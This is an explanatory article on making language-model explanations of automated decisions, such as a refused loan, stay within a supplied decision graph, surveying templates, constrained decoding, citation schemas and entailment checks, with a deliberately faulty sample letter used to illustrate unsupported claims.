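# Keeping a language model's explanation of a decision within the supplied evidence

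## A decision graph, its narrator and the three things an explanation can add

Lenders, schools and public agencies use software that makes decisions by applying rules, solving an optimisation problem or running a statistical model. The software records numbers, rule identifiers and intermediate results. Most of the people affected cannot read this record, so a common design has a language model turn it into ordinary prose. *VERITYGATE* (Gupta, 2026) describes such a system for credit-card recommendations, in which an optimiser picks the best one to three cards for a user's spending and a language model then writes the reasons. Gupta reports that even with the full record in the prompt, language models cite cards that do not exist, flip the signs of numbers and invent plausible-sounding facts.

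A *decision graph* records a decision as nodes (facts, rules, intermediate results and the outcome) and directed *edges* that show what each result depends on. The *narrator* is the language model that turns the graph into prose, and it has no part in the decision. The nodes it receives are *source nodes*, each with an identifier that the explanation can cite. A *claim* is the smallest statement in the explanation that someone can check by itself. For example, "your income is 2,400 and your debts take 45% of it" contains two claims.

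### Where the graphs come from

A rule engine can produce a decision graph with little extra work, because the chain of facts and rules behind its answer is already a proof. In *Hybrid AI Patterns*, a catalogue of ways to couple language models with rules, Handschuh, Wiegand and Raichle (2026) give the example of a clerk who asks whether the office can pay an invoice. The rules determine the answer and supply the proof, and the model only phrases the answer. They advise either tying every sentence of the explanation to a node of the proof or using fixed templates, and rejecting prose that adds facts that are not in the proof.

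Explaining an optimiser's decision takes more work, because a solver returns a best plan without reasons. *Constraint Reasoning and Large Language Models Join Forces* (Lera-Leri, Bistaffa and colleagues, 2026) starts from a user's challenge, such as a student asking why a degree plan contains cybersecurity instead of computational finance. The method turns the challenge into an extra constraint and looks for a plan that satisfies it and is no worse than the recommended one. If the original plan was the best, no such plan exists, and the method extracts a minimal set of constraints that cannot all hold together. It then attaches a sentence template to each constraint, links the constraints into a "graph of reasons" and passes the graph to the language model.

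Ordinary business software can build a graph from its logs. Huynh, Tsakalakis and colleagues (2022) did so for a simulated credit-card refusal in *A Methodology and Software Architecture to Support Explainability-by-Design*. They require the record to trace each outcome back to whatever influenced it and to assign responsibility for each action to a person or a piece of software. They stress that someone must still select from this record and put the selection into words to produce an explanation. Their system does that with hand-built sentence plans. They excluded generative models because a legally required explanation must not mislead the person who receives it.

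Statistical models give the least detailed graphs. The usual record is a list of attributions, often computed with SHAP, which assigns each input a signed number for how much it raised or lowered the score. One can read this list as a graph with a weighted edge from each input to the outcome, but no rules or intermediate steps.

### A refused loan

Take a loan application that a lender's software has refused, leaving this graph:

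| Node | Content | Rests on |
|---|---|---|
| N1 | Monthly income: 2,400 | |
| N2 | Monthly debt payments: 1,080 | |
| N3 | Debt-to-income ratio: 45% | N1, N2 |
| N4 | The lender's internal rule: refuse above 40% | |
| N5 | Late payment in March: recorded, not used | |
| N6 | Refusal, provisional until a person reviews it | N3, N4 |

The ratio is 1,080 divided by 2,400. Edges run from N1 and N2 to N3, and from N3 and N4 to N6. No edge touches N5. An explanation that stays inside the graph might read:

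> Your monthly debt payments of 1,080 (N2) are 45% of your monthly income of 2,400 (N1, N3). Our own lending rule is to refuse above 40% (N4), so we have refused the application. The refusal is provisional until a person reviews it (N6).

Now compare this one:

> Your monthly income is unstable (N1). A late payment in March contributed to the refusal (N5). The law requires a final refusal when debt payments exceed 40% of income (N4, N6).

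Every sentence of the faulty letter cites an existing node on the right topic, but each is wrong in a different way.

An **unsupported fact** is a claim about the case whose content is in no source node. N1 gives the amount of the income but not how it varies from month to month. A language model would presumably write that the income is unstable because that is plausible in a refused application. *NEURON* (2026), which describes a system that explains clinical predictions, reports the same fault: the model added information to the narrative that could not be derived from its input, despite explicit rules and five separate sources of knowledge. The paper gives no rate, but it reports that a small local model was much worse than a larger one. In credit, education and employment, *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens, 2026) found that particular input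 values triggered plausible but false statements about the people concerned. Those values are unevenly spread across social groups, so the false statements are too.

The definition must specify what counts as being "in" a node. "Your ratio is five points over our limit" appears nowhere in the graph, but it follows from N3 and N4 by subtraction and should be allowed. "Your debts are high" is harder to judge, because N4 supports only "too high for this lender" and no node supports a judgement about debts in general. Whoever runs such a system has to decide beforehand which arithmetic and which paraphrases to allow, or two checkers will disagree about the same sentence.

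An **unsupported edge** is a claim that one thing caused, justified or outweighed another when the graph records no such connection. The late payment happened, but its role in the refusal appears only in the letter. An applicant who remembers the late payment has good reason to believe the claim, and may spend months repairing a payment history that didn't affect the outcome.

Two studies show this in working code. *Temporal Counterfactual Explanations of Behaviour Tree Decisions* (2025) concerns robots whose actions follow a branching control structure, and it includes a comparison with language models that had to supply the reasons for a decision. A reason passed the test if changing that variable would have produced the outcome in question. The models consistently named variables that failed, and the smaller model almost always included at least one. These models had to work out the causes,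 which is harder than reading edges off a finished graph. In *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, Pratama and Tseng (2026) did supply the connections. Their narrator, a small model of 2.7 billion parameters, received four signed factors behind a credit score and described three of them as raising the risk when the record had them lowering it. This was a single audited case, so it shows that the fault occurs but provides little evidence of how often.

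An explanation can easily add an edge by accident when it makes a claim about what would have happened. A debt payment of 960 is 40% of 2,400, so the graph supports "with payments of 960 or less, our 40% rule would not have applied". But the graph does not record that passing N4 leads to approval, so it does not support "with payments of 960 or less, you would have got the loan". Some other rule might still have refused the application. The extra solver step used by Lera-Leri and colleagues helps here because it tests the alternative and puts the result in the graph for the narrator to report.

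Negative claims raise a similar difficulty. "The late payment did not count against you" is fine here because N5 has a note that the lender did not use it. If the graph only lacked an edge from N5, the sentence would depend on the assumption that the graph lists every influence. In Handschuh and colleagues' rule language, a missing fact counts as unknown unless the programmer has marked that kind of fact as complete.

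**Unsupported authority** is wording that gives the decision, a rule or a source more standing, finality or certainty than the graph records. In "The law requires a final refusal", the words "law", "requires" and "final" each do this.

### Who decided, under what rule, and how finally

Authority is worth taking apart, because the pieces go wrong separately and need separate fields in the graph.

One piece is who made the decision. The lender's software applied the lender's rule, but the phrase "the law requires" attributes the decision to a legislature. "Our credit team concluded" would also misattribute it, since no person has looked at the case yet. This matters legally in the European Union, where the AI Act classifies credit scoring as high-risk. As Van den Bulck and colleagues note, Article 86 entitles a person affected by a decision based on such a system to a clear explanation of the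 system's role in it. A letter that misreports who or what decided does not provide that explanation.

An explanation can also misstate a rule's authority. N4 is house policy, which the lender can change or waive and other lenders may not share. An applicant who mistakes it for law has no reason to ask for an exception or apply elsewhere. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (Taranukhin and Shwartz, 2026) lists the corresponding fault in legal answers as an error of "authority status", in which the system presents a dissent, a trial ruling or a secondary source as controlling law. Rules also differ in how strictly they bind. *ABDA-NL* (2026), a tool for exploring structured arguments such as those in a property dispute, uses sentence templates that mark rules without exceptions with "necessarily" and rules that other considerations can defeat with "normally".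 Because the templates set this wording, a language model cannot strengthen it.

An explanation can also make a result sound more final or certain than it is. N6 is provisional, but an explanation could present it as final. With statistical models, the more common problem is overstated certainty. For example, a recorded 70% likelihood of credit risk does not support "you will be unable to repay". Taranukhin and Shwartz also have a category for this, "epistemic overreach", which covers confident advice given when the authority is missing or in conflict or the facts are unknown. Moghaddam (2026), in *Compliance-by-Construction Argument Graphs*, proposes a graph with separate node types for assumptions and uncertainty. Each qualifier then has its own identifier, so a program could check whether the text leaves it out.

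The narrator can reliably state where a rule came from only if the graph records it. If N4 contained only "refuse above 40%", "the law requires" would still be unsupported, but the narrator would have no correct wording to replace it and would have to guess the rule's source or omit it.

### Why a valid citation does not show support

A citation is valid if the identifier it names is in the graph, which a program can check by looking the identifier up in a list. Citations support a claim if what the cited nodes and edges record is enough for the claim to follow, so checking support means comparing meanings. Every sentence in the faulty letter has valid citations, but none is supported by them. Constrained decoding, which blocks any token that would break a set rule as the model writes, can make invalid identifiers impossible, but it would not change this letter because the identifiers are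 already valid.

In Taranukhin and Shwartz's legal example, someone has lost a federal civil case in the United States against the Department of Veterans Affairs and asks whether they have 30 days to appeal. An answer of "yes" can cite a real and relevant rule of appellate procedure, which gives 30 days in civil cases. But the answer is wrong for this person, because the next paragraph of the same rule gives 60 days when a federal agency is a party.

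How often real sources fail to support the claims that cite them will vary by field. *OpenBioRQ* (2026), a benchmark of unsolved biomedical questions for research agents, includes an audit of whether cited papers exist and whether they support the claims. Nearly all the citations pointed to real papers. Two language models then judged, from titles and abstracts, whether each real paper supported the claim beside it. One found no support in 15.9% of cases and the other in 10.6%. Partial support was far more common. For DeepSeek-V4, which produced 3,342 real citations, one judge found full support for 41% and partial support for 46%. These figures are rough, because one of the two judges was also among the models being audited. Narrators of decision graphs may well do better, since a one-line node about income is much easier to match against a claim than a scientific abstract. Still, enough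 real papers failed to fully support their claims that checking whether a source exists should not replace checking whether it supports the claim.

Requiring a citation for every claim does not close this gap. In Moghaddam's design, a deterministic check rejects any claim without a link to evidence, unless someone has marked it as an assumption for human approval. The faulty letter would meet this requirement, and Moghaddam says that such links do not guarantee correctness or completeness. Gupta acknowledges a related limit in *VERITYGATE*. The narrator writes prose and a structured list of the identifiers, names and numbers it has used, but the check covers only the list. A narrator that lists N1 and the figure 2,400 can therefore write "unstable" in the prose without the check detecting it.

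*How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) also distinguishes between a citation that is correct (the source supports the claim) and one that is faithful (the model used the source to produce the claim). A model can recall an answer from training and cite a document that happens to agree. Faithfulness matters less to the loan applicant than to the lender. The narrator did not make the decision, so the applicant doesn't need to know how it arrived at a true sentence about N4. The lender does need to know, because a narrator that relies on patterns from training instead of the supplied graph will be right only as long as the graph resembles typical ones.

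### A faithful account of a wrong graph

An explanation is *faithful to the graph* when the graph supports its every claim. Whether the graph is true to the decision is a separate question, which comparing the text with the graph cannot answer. Suppose a fraud filter had blocked the application, and the software filled in N3 and N4 afterwards because its form required a reason. The well-behaved letter above would still be faithful to the graph, but it would give the applicant a false account. Research on narratives of statistical models usually assumes this second kind of fidelity. *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (2026) measures faithfulness by comparing the narrative with the output of the explanation method, and explicitly assumes that this output is fully faithful to the model.

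How safe the assumption is depends on where the graph came from. If a rule engine derived N6 from N3 and N4, and the graph is the trace of that derivation, the graph can differ little from how the decision was made. A graph built from attributions can differ much more. Pratama and Tseng call an attribution list evidence about a model and "not a transcript of it". When they ran SHAP and another common method, LIME, on the same credit model, the two shared 80% of their ten most important features but agreed only weakly on the order (a rank correlation of 0.43, not statistically significant). A narrator that names the "most important reason" could therefore be faithful to one method's graph and unfaithful to the other's, even though both graphs describe the same credit model.

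The position paper *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (Wang, 2026) separates three achievements: predicting a decision, generating a coherent and plausible rationale for it, and explaining it, which means giving an account that there is good reason to think tracks whatever produced or shaped the decision. A system that pairs a good predictor with a persuasive narrator can do the first two and still fail at the third. Wang is writing about language models that account for human choices, where no record of the process exists, so the argument applies to software only by analogy. A narrator given only the result "loan refused" could at best generate a rationale. If the narrator is given the decision graph and must stay within it, its text deserves to be credited as an explanation to the same extent as the graph.

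Wang proposes looking for evidence that would come out differently if the account were wrong, which can be easy to get for software. The lender can lower N2 to 900, which brings the ratio to 37.5%, and run the decision again. If the refusal stands, something outside the recorded path is producing it. The lender can also delete N5, which should not change the result.

Wang discusses an opposing view that explanation is a practice between people, so a rationale counts as an explanation if it helps someone understand or contest a decision. Wang accepts this for text aimed at users and denies only that such a rationale earns the stronger scientific credit. For a refused applicant, the two standards are closer than this suggests, because contesting a reason that did not affect the decision does not help the applicant.

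A graph can also accurately record a decision that was based on a wrong fact. If the applicant earns 2,900 a month but the lender's software used 2,400, N1 correctly records the figure used in the refusal. The faithful letter states that figure, so the applicant can see the mistake and object. The faulty letter cites N1 to support the word "unstable" but doesn't give the amount.

### Leaving things out

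An explanation can also fail by leaving things out, which the three additions don't cover. "We have refused your application (N6)" adds almost nothing to the graph, but it is nearly useless to the reader. Omissions therefore need their own measure, which the better studies include. Lera-Leri and colleagues measure errors and missing reasons separately, and report that the graph of reasons improved both. Van den Bulck and colleagues score faithfulness separately from coverage of the important features. They found that differences in coverage between social groups appeared when the prompt disclosed a protected attribute such as sex or age, and mostly went away when the researchers withheld it. Differences in faithfulness came from the applicants' other data, and a more faithful model removed them.

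Leaving out a qualifier is the one omission that can also count as an addition. "We have refused your application" omits the word "provisional", so a reader will take the refusal as final. That is more finality than N6 records, so the wording counts as unsupported authority under the definition above, even though the narrator has added no words.

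## What restricting the output can guarantee

Every citation in the faulty loan letter points to a real node, but a valid citation doesn't limit what the language model can write beside it. A designer can restrict the explanation before the model writes anything. Templates fix every word of it. Other restrictions fix only part, such as a citation field, a path through the graph or a quoted passage, and leave the rest to the model.

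A guarantee from restricting the output holds for every output of any model, whereas a measured error rate applies to the models and data in one study. But the guarantee covers only the restricted part of the output.

### Sentences written in advance

A template is a sentence with slots, such as "Your monthly debt payments of [N2] are [N3] of your monthly income of [N1]". Ordinary code, not a language model, fills the slots with values recorded in the nodes, so the software can produce only sentences that someone wrote beforehand.

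Logic programming suits this well because each conclusion comes with the rules and facts behind it. *XAI-LAW* (Dovier, Dreossi and colleagues, 2026) encodes articles of the Italian Criminal Code as logical rules and attaches sentence templates to them with a tool called xclingo2. In one example, the program contains the facts that Carlo caused Beatrice a skin lesion and intended to harm her. The tool prints the conclusion that Carlo injured Beatrice, with the sentences for the supporting facts and rules indented beneath it. Each level of indentation represents a step in the derivation, so the tool cannot print a reason that the derivation did not use.

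Every explanation is guaranteed to be faithful to the graph if every template correctly describes its rule or fact, because the text contains only descriptions of nodes and the recorded connections between them. But a person writing a template can add a claim that the program doesn't support. The template for injuries in *XAI-LAW* begins "It is evident that", although no fact or rule in the program records how evident anything is. The program will print this phrase in every injury case, however weak the evidence. However, a reviewer can find the phrase by reading one line of code, and deleting it corrects every later explanation.

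Dovier and colleagues also show how a graph can supply the right authority. In Italy, earlier judgments are only suggestions and do not become part of the code. When the system learns a rule from past judgments, it adds a marker to any conclusion that uses the rule. The marker shows users whether the outcome rests on a judgment or only on the articles, and a template can print it as easily as a name.

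Databases offer a way to avoid writing a template for each rule. *Explaining Natural Language Query Results* (Deutch, Frost and Gilad, 2020) describes software that lets a user ask a question in English, such as which organisations have authors who published in database conferences after 2005. The software translates the question into a formal query and records which words became which parts of the query. The database engine then records *provenance*, meaning which stored values satisfied each part. The software combines the two records to find the value that matched each phrase, and puts those values into the user's own sentence. One answer reads "TAU is the organization of Tova M. who published 'OASSIS...' in SIGMOD in 2014".

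Every name and date in that sentence comes from a stored row, but the connections between them come from the translated query, which may be wrong. Deutch and colleagues give the example of software that takes "after 2005" to mean the year the conference began. It would still return real values, but for a different question. Showing the paper, venue and year at least gives the user a chance to notice the mistake.

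Templates can also be repetitive. In an example from Deutch and colleagues, five combinations of author and paper put TAU on the list, so a naive system would print five nearly identical sentences. They instead group combinations that share an author or a venue, or replace the details with counts. Both methods are deterministic, and counting drops information but adds none.

### A citation field that accepts only supplied identifiers

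A schema fixes the form of the output. For the loan, it might require a list of records, each with a text field for one claim and a source field that accepts only N1 to N6. Putting this rule in the prompt does not guarantee that the narrator will follow it. A parser that rejects any record with an unknown identifier guarantees that readers never see such a record, though some attempts will fail. Constrained decoding guarantees that the narrator cannot write an unknown identifier in the source field.

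None of these methods ensures that the citation is correct. In *GenProve*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured form and content separately. They asked 14 language models to answer questions from supplied documents and to tag each sentence with a document number, a sentence number and a type of support. They compared these tags with reference tags that GPT-4o had drafted and human experts had checked. Their score, F1, combines the share of a model's tags that were right with the share of the expected tags it gave, on a scale of 0 to 100.

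| Model | Outputs in valid format | F1 of the tags |
|---|---|---|
| Baichuan2-7B | 26.6% | 3.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 99.85% | 20.1 |
| GPT-5 | 99.85% | 17.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 42.9 |
| GenProve (an 8-billion-parameter model trained for this task) | 99.85% | 51.2 |

The F1 scores make the citations look worse than they are. A tag counts only if the document, the sentence and the type of support all match the reference, so a reasonable citation of a neighbouring sentence scores nothing. When only the document had to match, GenProve's score rose to 92.4. Newer models than those tested may well do better. But the table shows that outputs with near-perfect form can vary widely in accuracy, so a lender learns little from knowing that its narrator's output always passes the parser.

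Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *TRACER*, apply a similar schema to models that use tools, such as text recognition, web search and a calculator. For each sentence of the answer, the model writes a record that names a tool call, a passage from that tool's output and a type of support. Three tests each return 0 or 1, and the citation's validity is their product:

$$v = v_{\text{call}} \times v_{\text{passage}} \times v_{\text{support}}$$

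The tests check whether the tool call exists, whether the passage comes from its output, and whether the passage supports the sentence in the way the record states. The results are multiplied, so one failure makes the product zero. In training, one invalid citation also reduces the reward for the whole answer to zero.

Code can check the first factor in this product by looking up the tool call in a list, and could check the second by searching for a string whenever the output is text. The third requires someone or something to compare meanings. For evaluation, Yu and colleagues use a language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, as the judge. It passed 93.6% of the trained model's answers, up from 77.5% before reinforcement learning. So even after training with a severe penalty, the judge found faulty citations in about one answer in sixteen. For "Your monthly income is unstable (N1)", the first two factors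 would be 1, so the product would equal the third.

A designer could tighten the schema by giving edges identifiers too and requiring one for every causal claim. The list would contain N3→N6 and N4→N6 but not N5→N6, so the narrator could not cite an edge from the late payment to the refusal. It could still write that the late payment contributed to the refusal and put N4→N6 in the source field. *VERITYGATE* has the same limit because it checks the narrator's list of identifiers and numbers but not the prose.

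### Following recorded paths

Constrained decoding can go beyond the citation field and restrict the stated connections. Most of the work on this uses *knowledge graphs*, which store facts as pairs of things joined by a named relation, such as a person, "place of birth" and a city. In Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Graph-constrained Reasoning*, a language model answers a question by first writing out a path through such a graph, and it can write only paths that exist. The method has four steps:

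1. The software lists every path up to a set length (two edges in the main experiments) from the things that the question mentions.
2. It writes each path as a line of text in a fixed format and splits the line into tokens.
3. It stores the lines in a *prefix tree*, which merges lines for as long as they begin in the same way and branches where they differ.
4. As the model writes, the software multiplies the probability of each possible next token by an indicator. The indicator is 1 if the text so far, with that token added, is the beginning of at least one stored line. Otherwise it is 0.

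With *q* for the question, *w* for the path (made up of tokens *w₁*, *w₂* and so on), *a* for the answer and *C* for the indicator, the probability of a path and an answer is

$$P(a, w \mid q) = P(a \mid q, w)\ \prod_{i} P(w_i \mid q, w_{<i})\; C(w_{\le i})$$

To apply this to the loan, start from the nodes that rest on nothing else, and add a line for the unused late payment so that the narrator can mention it correctly:

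- N1 income leads to N3 ratio leads to N6 refusal
- N2 debt payments leads to N3 ratio leads to N6 refusal
- N4 lending rule leads to N6 refusal
- N5 late payment: not used

Suppose the narrator has written "N5 late payment" and gives "leads to" a probability of 80%, because late payments often do lead to refusals. The calculation might go like this (treating each phrase as one token):

| Continuation | Model's probability | Indicator | Product | After rescaling |
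|---|---|---|---|---|
| "leads to" | 0.80 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ": not used" | 0.05 | 1 | 0.05 | 1 |
| anything else | 0.15 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The model can no longer write the false edge. Even if it had already written "N5 late payment leads to", "N6 refusal" would have an indicator of 0, because no stored line begins with "N5 late payment leads to N6 refusal".

The last column follows from the usual implementation of the rule, which sets the score of each blocked token to minus infinity and rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to one. Here, that raises the probability of one continuation from 5% to 100%. The finished line doesn't show that the model had given a false edge a higher probability, and the model may well write that edge once the constraint is lifted.

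Luo and colleagues tested what the constraint contributes by removing it. They used two sets of questions about the knowledge graph Freebase, the simpler WebQSP and the harder CWQ. For the questions the model answered correctly, they measured how often its path existed in the graph. With the constraint, the figure was 100% on both sets, as the constraint guarantees. Without it, the figure fell on both sets, to 48.1% on CWQ. The share of questions answered correctly also fell on WebQSP but hardly changed on CWQ.

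In one of their examples, a correct answer accompanies an invalid path. Asked where the American football player JaMarcus Russell is from, the unconstrained model wrote a path giving Tampa as his place of birth, then correctly answered "Mobile, Alabama". Similarly, a narrator receives the correct outcome in advance, so it will report the refusal correctly whether or not the reasons it gives are real. Checking the outcome therefore does not test the explanation.

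However, the 48.1% figure does not estimate how often a loan narrator would invent reasons. In this design, the prompt contains the question and the things it mentions, and the constraint is the model's only access to the graph, so removing the constraint also removes the evidence. The figure also excludes every question the model answered wrongly.

### Updating the allowed paths during writing

*Decoding on Graphs* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) comes closer to a narrator's situation because it puts the whole graph in the prompt. At first the model may write only facts that involve something named in the question, but each fact it writes makes the neighbouring facts available too. After each complete fact, the model can comment freely until it writes a marker that opens the next fact, when the constraint returns.

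On the loan graph, a narrator explaining N6 could begin with N3→N6 or N4→N6. If it chose N3→N6, it could next choose N1→N3, N2→N3 or N4→N6. No sequence of steps reaches N5.

This suits a decision graph better than a single path does. The refusal depends on both N3 and N4. The path from N1 through N3 to N6 is valid, but it leaves out the rule in N4, so a reader might conclude that the income alone led to the refusal. Li and colleagues' method can collect both branches in one chain, but the model can stop before the chain includes both. A designer who wants the complete reason must also require the chain to include everything the outcome directly depends on.

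Li and colleagues tested three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on the same prompt with and without the constraint. On questions that needed at least two facts, between 11% and 20% of the facts that the unconstrained models wrote were either missing from the graph or unconnected to what came before, even though the models had been given the graph and three worked examples. With the constraint, there were no such errors. Larger and newer models would presumably make fewer of these errors without the constraint, but only the constraint guarantees that there are none.

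The benefits beyond validity were modest. Accuracy rose by between 0.5 and 3.4 percentage points across three sets of questions. When compared with reference chains of the facts needed to answer, the constrained models' chains scored between 69 and 80 out of 100 on F1, in some cases only slightly better than the unconstrained models' chains. Every fact in the constrained chains was real and connected, but the chains still often included the wrong facts or left out some that were needed.

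### Where the path guarantee ends

A true path can be irrelevant to the question. When Luo and colleagues' system was asked which electorate the Australian politician Anna Bligh represented, it followed a real path from Bligh through a government position to Queensland, and answered "Queensland". The correct answer was the district of South Brisbane.

Their tests of different models suggest that results depend heavily on which valid paths the model chooses. The constraint allowed Llama 3.1 8B to write only valid paths, but the model had not been trained to pick useful ones. ChatGPT, working from those paths, answered 28% of the WebQSP questions correctly. When Luo and colleagues first trained Llama to pick useful paths, ChatGPT answered 93% correctly. With no paths, it answered 59% correctly, so true but unhelpful paths seem to have done more harm than good. For the loan, the equivalent would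 be a letter that explains at length how the software calculated the ratio but never mentions the limit.

The text after the path is also unrestricted. In the formula above, the indicator multiplies the tokens of the path but not the answer, *P(a | q, w)*. Luo and colleagues' system lifts the constraint after each path, lets the small model propose an answer, and then passes ten paths and their proposed answers to a larger model, which writes freely. *Graph-Mediated Large Language Model Systems in the Agentic Era* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a survey of such systems, makes the same distinction. A completed path belongs to the stored set, but the constraint does not apply to the proposed answers or to how the larger model combines them. The survey also treats matching the intended question as a separate requirement. A narrator could write "N4 lending rule leads to N6 refusal" under the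 constraint and continue with "so the law left us no choice".

Free text between facts can introduce false connections too. *ReFactX* (Pozzi, Palmonari and colleagues, 2025) constrains single facts instead of paths, which lets it store 800 million Wikidata facts in a 95-gigabyte index. The model writes a command when it needs a fact, the constraint applies until the fact is complete, and the model then returns to writing freely. Each constrained fact comes from the index, but nothing requires one fact to connect to the next. On the loan graph, a narrator could state N5 and N6 correctly and join them with "therefore".

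Their prompt also tells the model that it can assume an event did not happen if it looks for proof and finds none. That may be sensible for trivia about famous people, but the same inference from a missing record to a negative claim caused difficulty with the late payment. The constraint cannot prevent this inference, because the model states its conclusion in free text.

The software writes each path using a fixed template. "Leads to" fairly describes an edge in a rule engine's proof. If the graph came from SHAP scores, the same words would present a contribution to a score as a cause of the outcome, and the constraint would reproduce that overstatement every time.

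### Exact quotation

A quotation rule lets the narrator write its own sentence but requires the passage it cites to appear word for word in the source. When Yu and colleagues prepared their training data, their instructions required every cited passage to match part of the tool's output character by character. For text, ordinary code can check this by searching for the passage in the source.

A match guarantees that the source contains those words in that order, but the quoted words may not keep their meaning out of context. N5 reads "Late payment in March: recorded, not used", and both "used" and "Late payment in March: recorded" pass because they are exact substrings of it. A narrator could also pass by quoting "Refusal" from N6 without "provisional until a person reviews it", or "refuse above 40%" from N4 without saying that this is the lender's internal rule.

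Requiring the narrator to quote whole nodes would prevent such cuts, and this is easy when each node is one line. It is harder with long documents, where the exception to a rule may be in the next paragraph, as in the appeal deadline example.

Exact matching also rejects some harmless text. "2400" does not match "2,400", and a translated letter will match almost nothing. Code can put numbers into a standard format before comparing them, but somebody has to write and test each such rule.

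Even so, requiring the model to quote the whole node makes unsupported claims much easier to challenge, though it doesn't prevent them. "Your monthly income is unstable (N1)" looks well supported to an applicant who cannot see the graph. With "Your monthly income is unstable (N1: 'Monthly income: 2,400')", the applicant can see that the node gives only an amount, which doesn't show that the income is unstable.

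### Why inference is the hard citation type

Most sentences in an explanation are not quotations, so both Wei and colleagues and Yu and colleagues have the model state how each source supports its sentence. They use the same three types:

- **Quotation** repeats the source's wording, with at most small changes. "Your debt-to-income ratio is 45%" does this with N3.
- **Compression** shortens one or more passages without adding to them. "We refused, subject to review" does this with N6.
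- **Inference** states a conclusion that the sources support but do not contain. "Your ratio is five points over our limit" follows from N3 and N4.

The types need different tests. Comparing strings is almost enough for quotation, but Wei and colleagues' definition includes close paraphrase, so requiring an exact match would reject some citations that they accept. For compression, a checker must confirm that the shorter version adds nothing and keeps what matters. For inference, it must identify every premise and decide whether the conclusion follows. Code can do this for a subtraction, but no general procedure exists for ordinary language.

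An unsupported fact will naturally be labeled an inference, because that is the only one of the three labels that allows new content into the explanation. If a narrator writes "Your monthly income is unstable" and labels it an inference from N1, it has filled in every field correctly. A parser cannot distinguish a false sentence with this label from a sound deduction.

Wei and colleagues found that the models did worst on inference. A language model scored the citations of each type from 0 to 5. GenProve received 4.43 for quotation, 2.45 for compression and 1.40 for inference, and no other model scored above 0.79 for inference. But part of the gap between inference and the other types probably comes from disagreement about labels. A model got zero for a type if the reference answer used that type and the model's answer did not, so a model that drew a sound conclusion but called it compression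 could lose all the points for inference.

The gap still matters for a narrator because the label determines which test is applied to its sentence. If a model often confuses inference with compression, a system that checks inferences more strictly will miss some of them. In Yu and colleagues' data, 67% of the citations were quotations and 23% were inferences, so inferences, the hard type, are too common to treat as an exception.

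For a decision graph, the simplest remedy is to let the software draw the inferences. The lender could add a node N7, "5 percentage points above the limit", that rests on N3 and N4. The narrator would then quote N7 instead of subtracting. With enough such nodes, the schema could drop the inference label, and a program could reject any sentence that needs it. The designer would have to anticipate which conclusions readers will want, but that is easier than judging every conclusion a language model might draw.

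A correct label does not show that the model relied on the source it cites. Yu and colleagues tried to address this when building their data by removing each cited passage, running the check again and discarding the record if nothing changed. They treat this as a filter, not proof, because a model may be able to recover the same information from elsewhere.

### Templates alone or fluent prose

The case for using templates alone is strongest when decisions are repetitive and the letters have legal consequences, as with a refused loan. The number of templates grows with the number of rules, not applicants, so a compliance officer can read them all before the first letter goes out. A mistake in a template will affect many people, but one correction fixes it for all of them. A language model's mistakes are scattered across letters, and finding one does little to help the lender find the next.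 Huynh and colleagues preferred hand-built sentence plans for much the same reason.

The resulting text reads badly. In *XAI-LAW*, the explanation contains the line "Carlo caused Beatrice to suffer skin lesion" and, directly beneath it, "Carlo caused skin lesion to Beatrice". The two lines stand for different steps in the derivation, but few defendants would see the difference. A language model could easily merge them. Better templates and the grouping methods of Deutch and colleagues would help, but someone has to build them, which would take a great deal of work for a system with thousands of rules or readers in many languages.

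There is some evidence of a trade-off between strict citation and good prose. Wei and colleagues trained their model with two rewards, one for matching the wording of a reference answer and one for correct citations. When they removed the wording reward, the F1 score for citations rose from 51 to 60, but BLEU, which measures overlap with the reference wording, fell from 42 to 25. This suggests that a designer who asks a model for both will have to give up some of each, although the result comes from a single training set-up and overlap with one reference answer is a crude measure of quality.

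The fact that people ask unanticipated questions is a weaker argument for fluent prose than it seems, because a fluent narrator has no more evidence than a template does. If an applicant asks whether paying off a car loan would lead to approval, the loan graph does not contain the answer, and fluent prose can only make that gap less visible. Prose does have an advantage for general questions, such as what a debt-to-income ratio is, because the answer makes no claim about the case.

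For a letter like this one, templates should supply at least the sentences that state the outcome, the reasons, the source of the rule and whether the decision is final. Applicants will act on these sentences, and there are few of them. A language model could choose their order or answer general questions in a separate part of the letter, but it should not write the words that join them. Words like "because", "so" and "despite" each imply a connection between two facts, so a model that adds only such words can still introduce a connection that the evidence doesn't support.

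## What checking the finished text can guarantee

A lender that wants more fluent letters than templates allow can let the narrator write freely and test each letter before sending it. The procedure has four steps:

1. Split the text into claims.
2. Attach each claim to the nodes it cites.
3. Test whether those nodes and their edges support the claim.
4. Drop, repair or replace any claim that fails.

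The guarantee depends on the test. If ordinary code checks for a property, every letter that passes has that property, just as with restrictions on the output. But deciding whether a sentence means no more than its nodes record requires an *entailment check*, in which a model judges whether a claim follows from the cited text. The model can be wrong, so passing this check makes a claim more likely to be sound but doesn't guarantee that it is.

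The three sentences of the faulty loan letter show what each test can catch:

| Test | "Your monthly income is unstable" (N1) | "A late payment in March contributed to the refusal" (N5) | "The law requires a final refusal" above 40% (N4, N6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifiers, names and numbers are in the graph | passes | passes | passes |
| Each number matches its own node | passes | passes | passes |
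| Claim type matches node type | passes, unless there is a type for trends | fails, if labelled as a reason | fails, if labelled as a legal rule |
| "Because" matches an edge | passes | fails | passes |
| Words of standing match the status fields | passes | passes | fails |
| Entailment check | should fail | should fail | should fail |

### Names and numbers

The simplest test compares every identifier, name and number in the letter with a list taken from the graph. It would catch a letter that cites N9 or gives the ratio as 54%. The faulty letter passes because it cites real nodes and its only figure, 40%, appears in N4.

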